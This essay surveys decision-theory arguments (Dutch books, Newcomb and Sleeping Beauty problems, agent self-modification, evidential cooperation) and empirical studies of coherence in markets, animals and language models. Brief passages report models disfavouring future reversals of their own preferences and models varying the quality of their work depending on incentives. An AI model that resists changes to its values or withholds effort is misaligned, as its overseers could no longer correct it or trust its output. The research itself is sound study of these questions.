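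An evidential program that gets the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and being the kind of program that pays is very expensive.

| Program | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Gets the message and loses $100 million | Gets no message and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
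| Would refuse | Gets no message and loses nothing | Gets the message and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

A causal program refuses, because the money can't prevent a scandal that has already happened.

Oesterheld and Conitzer list other cases in which new information makes an evidential agent abandon a plan it would have paid to commit to, including a baseball bet from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. A horse race can show how such a change of plan loses money. Suppose Arrow beats Bolt in 90% of their races. A bet on Arrow wins $10 or loses $20, and a bet on Bolt wins $20 or loses $10. Without further information, an evidential agent bets on Arrow and makes an average of $7 a race.

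Now suppose a perfect forecaster tells the agent, just before it bets, whether its bet will win. If it hears that it will win, backing Bolt means winning $20 instead of $10. If it hears that it will lose, backing Bolt means losing $10 instead of $20. So it always backs Bolt and loses $7 a race on average.

The evidential theorist can reply much as the causal theorist did. Before the forecast, a commitment to Arrow is evidence that the agent will hear good news. Afterward, the agent has already heard the news, so the commitment is no longer evidence about it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this kind of reply for transparent boxes, where the change happens when the agent sees the contents. They think evidential theorists would be hypocritical to reject the same reply when causal theorists use it about Newcomb's problem.

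### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Some of the most careful Dutch books involve a puzzle about memory loss. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. "Halfers" think that on waking, her credence in heads should be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3.

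In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs $15 and pays $30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her one that costs $10 and pays $20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 on the first bet and makes $10 on the second. If it lands tails, she makes $15 on the first bet but loses $10 twice, so she ends up $5 poorer either way.

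Hitchcock's Dutch book works only against causal halfers. An evidential halfer assumes that whatever she does now, she also does on any other waking day. So she sees the second bet as an even chance of winning $10 or losing $20, and declines it. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this reasoning to defend halfers and argues that causal decision theory doesn't suit the problem. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) gives a Dutch book against causal thirders. Together with Hitchcock's, it makes a case against causal decision theory whichever credence Beauty adopts.

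Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, found a variant that works on evidential agents, whether they are halfers or thirders. In this variant, Beauty always wakes on both days, and again doesn't remember Monday on Tuesday. One coin toss determines whether her Monday room is white or black. If a second coin lands "grey", her Tuesday room is grey, and if it lands "opposite", her Tuesday room is white or black, whichever she didn't have on Monday.

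Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands on grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet that costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin landed on opposite.

| Second coin | First bet | Second bet, Monday | Second bet, Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +$22 | −$24 | No offer | −$2 |
| Opposite | −$20 | +$9 | +$9 | −$2 |

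Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three equally likely possibilities remain: it is Monday and the coin landed on grey, it is Monday and the coin landed on opposite, or it is Tuesday and the coin landed on opposite. Her credence in "opposite" is therefore 2/3. If she follows causal decision theory, she values the ticket at 2/3 × $33 = $22, so she declines to pay $24 for it.

An evidential Beauty notices that she would face the same choice in a black room. If she accepts now, she would surely accept there too. She expects to win $18 over the two days if the coin landed on opposite and to lose $24 if it landed on grey, for an average gain of 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4. So she accepts in either room and loses $2 for certain.

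Conitzer explains that the evidential Beauty goes wrong in a white room because she counts the black-room bet when it wins, but being in a white room has ruled out the one case where that bet loses. A causal Beauty avoids this bias because she ignores the other room.

An evidential decision theorist could deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. Conitzer compares this to seeing Kim be kind to someone on her left and refusing to infer that she would be kind to someone on her right. The bookmaker could also show Beauty a brain scan proving that room color doesn't influence her decisions, and 99% confidence in this would be enough.

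Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, to answer those who would dismiss the bets for depending on it. Two Beauties share a bank account. One wakes whenever the original would have woken in the white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in the black room. If they are psychological twins and can't communicate, each assumes that the other will choose as she does, and together they lose the same $2. Conitzer concedes that a joint loss by two agents is less clearly irrational than a loss by one. He also suggests that evidential theorists could restrict their theory to cases where an act is evidence about a predictor or something else in the environment, though he doubts that this would be easy to do coherently.

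Exploitation arguments therefore don't always favor the same theory. A causal agent loses money on the two-box offer and an evidential agent loses money on Conitzer's bets, even though both satisfy the standard axioms at each moment of choice. Which agent loses more depends on the offers they meet.

### Why "which theory wins" has no neutral measure

Oesterheld argues that we can't settle the matter neutrally by asking which agents end up richer, because comparing the results of two theories already requires a view about how to evaluate choices. In Newcomb's problem, agents who take one box win $979,000 more on average than agents who take both. But if we consider a single agent and hold the contents of its boxes fixed, it would get $1,000 more by taking both. The first comparison uses evidential reasoning and the second uses causal reasoning, so each favors the theory it is based on.

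Schwarz accepts that almost all one-boxers leave with $1 million while most two-boxers leave with $1,000, but he still thinks taking both boxes is rational, because the one-boxers had better options to choose from. Many of his opponents hold that if a way of deciding reliably makes agents poorer, that is a reason to stop calling it rational. Both sides agree on the amounts, so comparing them can't resolve the disagreement.

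No decision theory does best in every problem because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, someone could always set up a problem that rewards agents just for using a different one. An agent fails their own, narrower test if it voluntarily loses money when it could have walked away with what it had. A prize for using some other theory can't make an agent fail that test. But Conitzer's Sleeping Beauty, who follows evidential decision theory, also fails it, so the test counts against more than one theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects to evidential decision theory on the ground that its gains in Newcomb problems don't generalize.

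### What self-modification changes

An agent considering whether to replace its decision theory will use its current theory to compare the alternatives, just as it uses its current preferences to judge other rewrites of itself.

Suppose a causal agent learns on Wednesday that Newcomb's predictor will examine it on Thursday. If the agent stays as it is, the predictor will probably expect it to take both boxes, and the agent will get $11,000 on average. If the agent rewrites itself to take one box, it will get $990,000 on average. The rewrite would cause the predictor to fill the box, so the agent has a reason to make it and would pay up to $979,000 to do so. Philosophers on both sides accept this much. Schwarz writes that it is uncontroversially right to bind yourself to one box before the prediction, if you can. He adds that your later self would then be an automaton carrying out your plan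 rather than making a decision.

If the predictor examined the agent on Tuesday, the causal agent has no reason to rewrite itself on Wednesday, because it calculates that the rewrite can't affect the contents of the box and would lose it $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that, at any time, a causal agent would choose a successor that does well in problems that begin after the rewrite, but not in those that began before it.

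A blackmail example shows how costly this can be. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a trading program $150 million each, unless the program pays him $100 million to disable it. He will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. If he hasn't yet seen the program's code, a program that uses causal decision theory will rewrite itself to refuse, and he won't release the virus.

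But suppose he already has a copy of its original code. He could work out from the code whether the program will rewrite itself, so a program that reliably would is safe. But the causal program treats his prediction as independent of what it does now, so it considers only that, if he did release the virus, refusing would cost $50 million more than paying. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite that would have protected it.

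An evidential agent also has reasons to rewrite itself, but they depend on what it has yet to learn. Before it sees the transparent boxes, it expects $990,010 if it binds itself to take one box on seeing the million, and $11,000 if it doesn't. Before the researcher's message about the scandal, it would bind itself to refuse, which lowers its average loss from $100.2 million to $0.6 million. On Sunday, Conitzer's Beauty would bind herself to decline the second bet, because accepting it in both rooms would lose her $3 on average. In each case, the agent does better by choosing a policy in advance than by choosing again after each observation. The simplest general fix is for the agent to stop reconsidering its policy after each observation, which makes it updateless from then on.

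Once it has seen the million, however, it has no reason to make that repair for the boxes in front of it, because doing so would only lose it $1,000.

So the rewritten agents still differ. Suppose each rewrites itself on Wednesday, the boxes are transparent, and the predictor accounts for any rewrite it foresees. The table shows what each agent does if it finds the second box full.

| Time of prediction | When the agent sees the million | Causal agent after its rewrite | Evidential agent after its rewrite | Agent that was updateless from the start |
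|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Friday | Takes one | Takes one | Takes one |
| Tuesday | Friday | Takes both | Takes one | Takes one |
| Tuesday | Tuesday | Takes both | Takes both | Takes one |

Self-modification brings all three theories into agreement about problems that begin after the rewrite. They disagree about older problems, because the causal agent's successor treats everything that had happened by Wednesday as fixed, while the evidential agent's successor treats only what it had learned by then as fixed. This disagreement would also affect whether the successors cooperate with distant agents whose code or history was settled earlier.

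The decision theory an agent starts with therefore matters, and it can depend on how people build the agent. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent that learns by repeating whatever has worked well ends up following evidential decision theory. In a series of Newcomb problems, such an agent would find that taking one box usually came with a million dollars. By contrast, Soares and Fallenstein point out that many narrow AI systems implicitly use causal decision theory, through diagrams in which the agent sets its act from outside.

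Agents that start with the same decision theory can still end up reasoning differently if they rewrite themselves at different times, as happened with the two machines that held the lottery gamble. Suppose one causal machine rewrites itself on Monday and an identical one on Friday, a predictor examines both on Wednesday, and both face Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. The first will take one box and the second will take both.

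## Evidence of coherence pressure in markets, evolution and language models

Evidence about coherence pressure comes from economic models of markets, experiments on animals, and measurements of large language models (LLMs). Some of the LLM studies also compare models with each other, so they bear directly on whether more coherent agents become more alike.

### How traders with wrong beliefs lose their wealth

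The market selection hypothesis holds that markets favor traders with more accurate beliefs. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) modeled consumers who disagree about an uncertain future. They proved that if no change could benefit one consumer without harming another, only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives in the long run. Complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event, meet this condition.

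A betting pool shows how the selection works. A coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Each day, each member bets all their savings on the next toss, dividing the money between heads and tails in proportion to their credences. This is the best strategy for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Those who bet on the winning side share the pool in proportion to their stakes on that side. Ann knows the true probability, and Ben is sure that the coin is fair. Cal initially considers all rates of heads equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. They begin with equal wealth, and exactly 60% of the tosses land heads.

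| Tosses | Ann's wealth compared with Ben's | Ann's wealth compared with Cal's |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 times | 8.2 times |
| 1,000 | About 560 million times | 26 times |
| 10,000 | More than 10⁸⁷ times | 81 times |

Each head multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Cal soon estimates the rate at close to 60%, but he never wins back what he lost while learning, and he slowly falls further behind. Blume and Easley found that, other things equal, markets select for Bayesian learners whose priors allow for the truth, and among those, for the ones with less to learn. In a later paper, they show that traders who meet the earlier conditions for survival may still not survive.

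A patient investor can end up richer than one with more accurate beliefs. If Ann spends 4% of her wealth each day and Ben spends 1%, Ben has almost three times as much as Ann after 100 tosses, even though he still wrongly thinks the coin is fair.

This market pressure differs from the one Omohundro described. Ben is perfectly coherent, and he loses to Ann because he is wrong about the coin. His losses don't correct him either, since they only move his money to other people. Utility functions don't affect survival in complete markets, except through patience, so the survivors can agree about the coin and still want quite different things.

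Blume and Easley also found that the hypothesis fails when markets are incomplete, and that utility functions can then affect who survives. Suppose farmers can store grain but can't trade on the weather. A farmer who wrongly expects a drought may store more than the neighbors do and end up richer. A farmer with the same fear who doesn't mind uneven consumption has no reason to store more. The economist Coury similarly concludes that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs whatever the traders' discount factors, and that some of these beliefs never come to match the truth. Real markets don't let people trade on every event, so disagreements can last. Markets can also protect an inconsistent trader, as Laibson and Yariv showed for consumers whose tastes change over time.

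### Circular choices in animals

Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, and doing so doesn't always require ranking options in a consistent order. Suppose two rivals forage in separate patches, and only the one that finds more food breeds. Each year two of three patches are in season. One animal chooses first, and the other gets the remaining patch. Each patch has three equally likely harvests.

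| Patch | Possible harvests | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 2, 4 or 9 | 5 |
| Marsh | 1, 6 or 8 | 5 |
| Wood | 3, 5 or 7 | 5 |

If the harvests are independent, Hill beats Marsh, Marsh beats Wood and Wood beats Hill, each in five cases out of nine. An animal that picks Hill over Marsh, Marsh over Wood and Wood over Hill therefore breeds as often as it can. Its choices look circular only if an observer leaves the rival out of the description. But if the animal followed the same rule with no rival around, an experimenter could take a little food from it for each swap and bring it back to the option it started with.

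Experiments have found both orderly and circular choices in animals. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports circular choices in a tiny worm. When offered two of three odors at a time, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The cycle didn't come from combining the choices of worms with different rankings, as can happen in a majority vote. The experimenters had to search for a particular combination of doses to produce it reliably.

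Yet *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* finds that the same species chooses between foods as if it were maximizing utility. It also lists reports of transitive choice in primates, birds, fish, bees and slime molds. Male fruit flies, for example, rank females from ten inbred strains in a consistent order. Ten strains form 120 groups of three, and about 30 would be circular if the flies' preferences were random. The paper cautions that consistent choices between pairs are not enough to establish utility maximization, because they don't show how an animal trades amounts of one good against another.

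The contrast between odors and foods fits Omohundro's view that evolution corrects mistakes only in situations that animals meet, though neither experiment tested that view. Consistency may also depend on the stakes. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found that monkeys chose more consistently when hungry, and one monkey made several circular choices among foods when she was full. Hunger may have made mistakes more harmful, or it may only have made the monkeys pay more attention.

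### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 LLMs which of two states of the world they would prefer and required them to answer "A" or "B". The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They usually repeated each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select the most informative pairs to ask about.

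They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The better these utilities predict choices left out of the fit, the closer the model's preferences are to a single ranking.

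| Property | Measure | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How strongly the model favors one option in a pair | Stronger preferences |
| Transitivity | Share of sampled triples that form a cycle | Fewer cycles, below 1% in the largest models |
| Fit to a utility function | Share of held-out choices that the fitted utilities predict | Better predictions |
| Expected utility | Gap between a lottery's utility and the expected utility of its outcomes | Smaller gap |
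| Use in open-ended answers | How often the model names its highest-utility option | More often, above 60% in the largest models |

The measure of completeness doesn't detect preferential gaps. A model that can't compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album still has to answer "A" or "B". If it picks each half the time, the fitting procedure assigns the egg and the album equal utility, just as if the model were indifferent. To find a gap, an experimenter would have to add a dollar to the egg and check whether the model still split its answers evenly. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that strong preferences could also be random.

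A model may produce fewer preference cycles only because it makes fewer random errors. Suppose a model has a perfectly consistent ranking but gets each pairwise comparison wrong, independently, with probability ε. Its answers about three outcomes will form a cycle with probability ε(1 − ε). If its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, cycles fall from 9% of triples to about 1%, although its preferences haven't changed. A model that answers at random produces cycles in 25% of triples.

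One result counts against the idea that capability removes inconsistencies in general. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. As models became more capable, their choices came closer to hyperbolic discounting, which is also common in people. A hyperbolic discounter might, for example, divide the value of a sum n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It would then prefer $1,000 now to $1,300 in four months, which it values at $929. But it would prefer $1,300 in sixteen months, worth $500 to it today, to $1,000 in twelve months, worth about $455. A year later it would reverse that second choice and might pay to do so. If coherence pressure were shaping these answers, we would expect more capable models to move toward exponential discounting, which never causes such reversals.

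### How much the wording matters

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on superficial features of the questions. The utilities stayed similar across seven languages and different phrasings and labels, and when long stretches of unrelated code came before the question.

A critic who reran part of the experiment found much larger effects. In one test, GPT-4o mini chose $30 for itself over saving a stranger's life 68% of the time. When the critic reversed the order of the options, the model almost always chose to save the life. Its explanation of the first choice described the options as two pieces of news, without mentioning that taking the money would let the stranger die. When the critic stated this outright, the model chose to save the life more than 99.9% of the time in either order.

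The same change of wording weakened the paper's finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. One of the paper's authors replied that he couldn't reproduce the choice of $30 and that the new wording described different states of the world, which a model could reasonably value differently. He agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said the exchange rates came closer to one-to-one when models reasoned before answering.

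A model that gives consistent answers under one wording can change its trade-offs under another. If the two wordings describe the same choice, someone could exploit the model by buying from it under one and selling to it under the other. Models also favor options listed in a particular position. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model that always answers "A" as indifferent, and averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities more accurate. But a model that swaps one good for another because of their order in the question can still lose money.

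Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also found significant limits to the reliability of surveys of LLMs' cultural values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, could produce a model's average numerical judgments of what things are worth, and finds the judgments inconsistent.

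### Choices with consequences

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had each model start work on whatever it chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, more capable ones had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Without the six models that most strongly favored one position on the page, the correlation was −0.60. When the models chose between professional tasks, the correlation without the most position-biased models was −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include the position-biased models, because choosing by position is incoherent whatever causes it.

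In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between investment portfolios. The models' choices were transitive in 95.7% to 100% of the groups of three portfolios tested. But the models didn't always treat identical portfolios alike, and they violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. All the models were risk-averse, but to quite different degrees, so they were closer to sharing a form of preference than a utility function.

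A more direct test of expected utility needs an agent's credences as well as its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a diagnosis. They then estimated how bad each model would have to consider a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferred decision for its diagnoses to make sense given those probabilities.

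If a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, a model that has to decide should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 20%. No such costs could explain a model that diagnosed it at 30% but not at 40%. Yamin and colleagues found substantial but imperfect consistency across four medical problems. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, had trouble describing the costs that best explained their own decisions.

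Consistent answers may also have little influence on what a model does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted about 94% of held-out choices. The models were then asked to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, with the promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

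| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, while the other two show that the models could change the quality of their work. For these tasks, at least, the fitted utilities described the models' questionnaire answers but not anything they worked toward.

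### Incoherence as variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure incoherence in another sense. They don't test whether a model violates the axioms of expected utility. They give a model the same task many times and calculate what share of its error comes from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts, rather than from bias, a consistent tendency to go wrong in the same way:

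error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The circling commuter has circular preferences, but it makes the same wasteful trip every day, so it would score zero on this measure if the task were to stay at home. An agent that tossed a coin between two equally good options would violate no axiom, but it would score above zero if an examiner counted one of them as wrong.

The score can also rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but the share due to variance rises from 25% to 50%.

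Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming and safety questionnaires, and found that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors became. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but no more consistent, and perhaps less, on the hardest ones. Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent.

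These findings are evidence against assuming that copies of one model will act alike on long, difficult tasks, because two attempts by the same model can fail in different ways. They don't refute the claim that capable models have fewer circular preferences.

### Answers to Newcomb-like questions

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) compares models by how often they give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions are about attitudes, such as whether late rising causes heart attacks if a gene causes both. Others test skill, such as one about whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she faces Newcomb's transparent boxes.

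Two models that answer at random agree on about 34% of the questions, but a higher rate doesn't establish that they share a decision theory. If half the questions tested skill, and two models got all of those right but guessed on the rest, they would agree about two-thirds of the time. Researchers would have to score the attitude questions separately, and even then a model's answer to a puzzle might not match what it would do if another program were really predicting its choice.

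### Three causes of similarity

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities. Wang and colleagues also found considerable agreement. When they ranked types of question by how much each model preferred them, the typical correlation between two models was about 0.79. The correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6 for professional tasks, and some pairs of models hardly agreed.

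Removing exploitable faults could explain why models have fewer cycles in their preferences, but not why they agree about what is good. Any consistent ranking eliminates cycles, and there are more than 10¹¹³⁴ ways to rank 500 outcomes. But less noise could make existing agreement easier to see. Suppose the true utilities of two models have a correlation of 0.9. If half the variation in each set of measurements is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.45. If noise falls to a twentieth of the variation, the measured correlation will be about 0.86, even though neither model's values have changed.

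Shared training better explains the agreement itself. Developers train LLMs on overlapping collections of text, then use similar methods to turn them into assistants. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the overlap in text is why the models' utilities converge. Some of the agreement concerns matters where an incoherent agent is unlikely to be exploited. When Wang and colleagues let models write on any topic, a classifier labeled 84% of 400 essays "contemplative". The same models did different things when given web access and other tools. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns.

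LLMs have also learned from textbooks on probability, economics and decision theory. A model could give coherent answers about lotteries because it imitates them, without ever having lost anything through incoherence. It might then follow expected utility in problems that look like textbook exercises but not in others. The hyperbolic discounting could likewise come from imitating ordinary human choices. These explanations overlap, since the textbooks are part of the shared training data.

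To separate the causes, researchers could test a model's preferences before and after the training that rewards it for completing tasks, to see whether cycles disappear mainly where they reduced its reward. They could also compare two models, one trained with texts about rational choice and one without. Wang and colleagues had no access to models at the earlier stage of training, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from the text and which from later training.

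None of these studies observed an agent repairing its own preferences. In the LLM experiments, people trained the models and researchers compared the results. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which the models' preference between two outcomes had reversed. The more capable the model, the more it disfavored reversals of its strong preferences, though the researchers stress that this doesn't show models resisting changes to their values.

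## Whether coherent agents would make correlated decisions

Some writers hope for convergence because it would let agents cooperate without meeting. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposed what is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The universe may contain a vast number of civilizations, most of them too far apart to exchange signals. If some distant agents reason about cooperation as we do, our decision to help them is evidence that they will decide to help us. This could give an agent a reason, by its own values, to serve goals it doesn't share.

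### What evidential cooperation asks of an agent

Oesterheld starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply "C" or "D" without communicating. Replying "C" gives each of the other players $2, and replying "D" gives the player $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying "D". But if all twenty reply "C", each gets $38, and if all reply "D", each gets $5. If the players are exact copies in identical circumstances and don't choose at random, they will all give the same reply, so a player who follows evidential decision theory will choose "C".

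Suppose that an agent cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains in its part of the universe. It can reduce suffering a bit more, which it values at 1, or it can support art and science, which agents elsewhere value at 100. One of those agents has more art than it needs but lives among many suffering animals that it could easily help. Neither agent can observe or repay the other. But if they reason alike, each can expect to do better by its own values by promoting the other's values.

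ECL therefore applies only to agents that care about places they will never see. They also need some idea of what other agents value and a way to provide it using few resources. Under the full form of ECL, an agent should maximize a weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions in its part of the universe, rather than its own utility function. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that the cooperators must all maximize the same sum to use every opportunity for mutual gain. For example, suppose each of two agents can produce either 10 units of utility for itself or 15 for the other. If each gives its own utility double weight, both will get 10. If they weight the two utilities equally, both will get 15.

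Coherence doesn't determine the weights, since any weighted sum of utility functions is itself a utility function. Treutlein suggests that agents might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains, because it is the only solution that satisfies a few plausible axioms. The agents would have to agree on that solution without communicating.

### How much correlation two agents need

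Suppose two agents who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5. A causal agent's choice can't affect the other's, so cooperating always looks worse to it by 1, and it defects even against an exact copy of itself.

For an evidential agent, the two options are worth

EU(cooperate) = 5 × P(other cooperates | I cooperate) − 1, and

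EU(defect) = 5 × P(other cooperates | I defect).

The agent cooperates only if doing so raises the probability that the other cooperates by more than 0.2. Oesterheld derives the general rule that the benefit must exceed the cost divided by this rise. If each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, the rise is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost.

Suppose a share f of coherent agents run the same decision procedure as our agent and so make the same choice, while the rest choose independently and cooperate half the time.

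| Share f | Chance the other cooperates if the agent does | Chance if the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 45% | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 65% | 35% | 2.25 | 1.75 |

The rise in probability is f regardless of how often the independent agents cooperate, so a share of 10% is too small to make cooperation worthwhile, but 30% is enough.

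### Why coherence doesn't set the share

Hofstadter wrote that schoolchildren don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is; they figure it out. Two children given this problem should both answer 39, so one child's answer is good evidence of the other's. But if the second child is given different numbers, the first child's answer is no evidence of the second's, even if both divide perfectly. Agents that maximize expected utility can likewise do the same kind of calculation and get unrelated results, because they start with different probabilities and utilities.

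The following agents all want as much as possible for themselves in the two-agent game, and all satisfy the axioms.

| Agent | Rise in probability it counts | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, with a prior that puts f at 30% | 0.3 | Cooperates |
| Evidential, with a prior that puts f at 10% | 0.1 | Defects |
| Causal, with a prior that puts f at 30% | None | Defects |
| Evidential, with a simplified model in which strangers choose independently | None | Defects |

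If these four types were equally common, the first agent would meet its own type a quarter of the time, which is just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. With six equally common types, the share would fall to one in six, which is too low. Distant agents also send no data, so evidence may never make the first two agents' estimates of f converge.

Treutlein models every agent as an expected-utility maximizer and adds the dependence between their choices as a separate assumption, without trying to explain where it comes from. He proves that if the agents' choices are independent, the only possible outcomes are Nash equilibria, in which each agent makes its best reply to what the others do. In the two-agent game, this means that both defect. Agents could therefore all be perfectly coherent and still have no cooperation of this kind.

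Agents can also make the same choice without the kind of correlation ECL requires. If an agent knows that 90% of distant agents will cooperate whatever it does, it expects a payoff of 3.5 from cooperating and 4.5 from defecting. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads a player's reply in Hofstadter's game and reliably predicts that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's choice is then hardly evidence about what the others will do, so an evidential player defects, though an updateless one might still cooperate. Learning more about distant civilizations could similarly remove an evidential agent's reason to cooperate with them.

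When Hofstadter tried a game like this on his friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the cooperators had tossed a coin, and another said he didn't want to go on record as a defector. This was a small, informal test on people, but it shows that intelligent players given the same letter can reach their answers in different ways.

### Similarity in the relevant reasoning

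Agents may not need to be alike in most respects for their decisions to be correlated. Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, explains that only similarities relevant to the decision count, such as the payoffs each agent expects. The color of the button each agent presses doesn't matter. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, treat correlation as a property of particular decisions, not of agents. Two agents could have different tastes in fruit, different priors about seeds and different rules for shopping, yet follow the same few steps when deciding whether to cooperate. Oesterheld adds that a decision theory can serve any goal, so agents who want different things may still decide in the same way.

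Chi and Aldred describe a scale of similarity that runs from a copy with different-colored shoes, through an identical twin and a randomly chosen human, to a randomly chosen intelligent being, which could be an AI. They expect the link between decisions to weaken along the scale but don't estimate how quickly, so we can't tell where the rise in probability would fall below 0.2.

The agents do have to share the reasons for their choice. As Oesterheld points out, if you do something only for a certain reason, your choice gives you no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. An agent that cooperates because of the argument for ECL gets evidence only about others who take that argument seriously.

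They also have to describe their choices in the same way. Chi and Aldred give an example with three agents, none of whom can repay the one that helps it:

| Agent | If it keeps | If it gives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gets $1 | B gets $4 |
| B | Gets $1 | C gets $5 |
| C | Gets $2 | A gets $7 |

If A thinks of its options as "keep" and "give", C faces the same choice, and A's giving is evidence that C will give. Chi and Aldred argue that all three would describe the choice this way if they knew they reasoned very similarly. But if A thinks of its choice as whether to give up $1 to produce $4, C doesn't face exactly the same choice, because C would give up $2 to produce $7. The axioms don't determine which description to use.

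Treutlein sees a further difficulty when two agents are similar but not identical. To estimate what the other will do, each has to work out the result of the other's reasoning while the other does the same. An agent therefore can't settle the probabilities first and then choose the best act. Treutlein thinks people can still make useful guesses, but he doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

### Many weak correlations

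In the two-agent game, only one other agent can provide the benefit. Oesterheld argues that in a large universe, much weaker correlations are enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, but the remaining billion do. If our cooperation makes each of them just 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

But the same correlations multiply the benefits of defecting. In a model by Chi and Aldred, 1% of a million agents share your values. Each agent can either spend $1 on its own values or produce $3 and divide it equally among all million agents' values. If you defect by spending the $1 on your own values, agents who share those values become more likely to do the same, so more money goes to what you want.

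The table shows how much money you can expect to go toward your values. The first row uses Chi and Aldred's numbers, and the other rows apply their formula to different numbers.

| Rise in probability for agents with your values | Rise for agents with other values | If you defect | If you cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | $21 | $30 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | $11 | $15 |
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | $21 | $15 |

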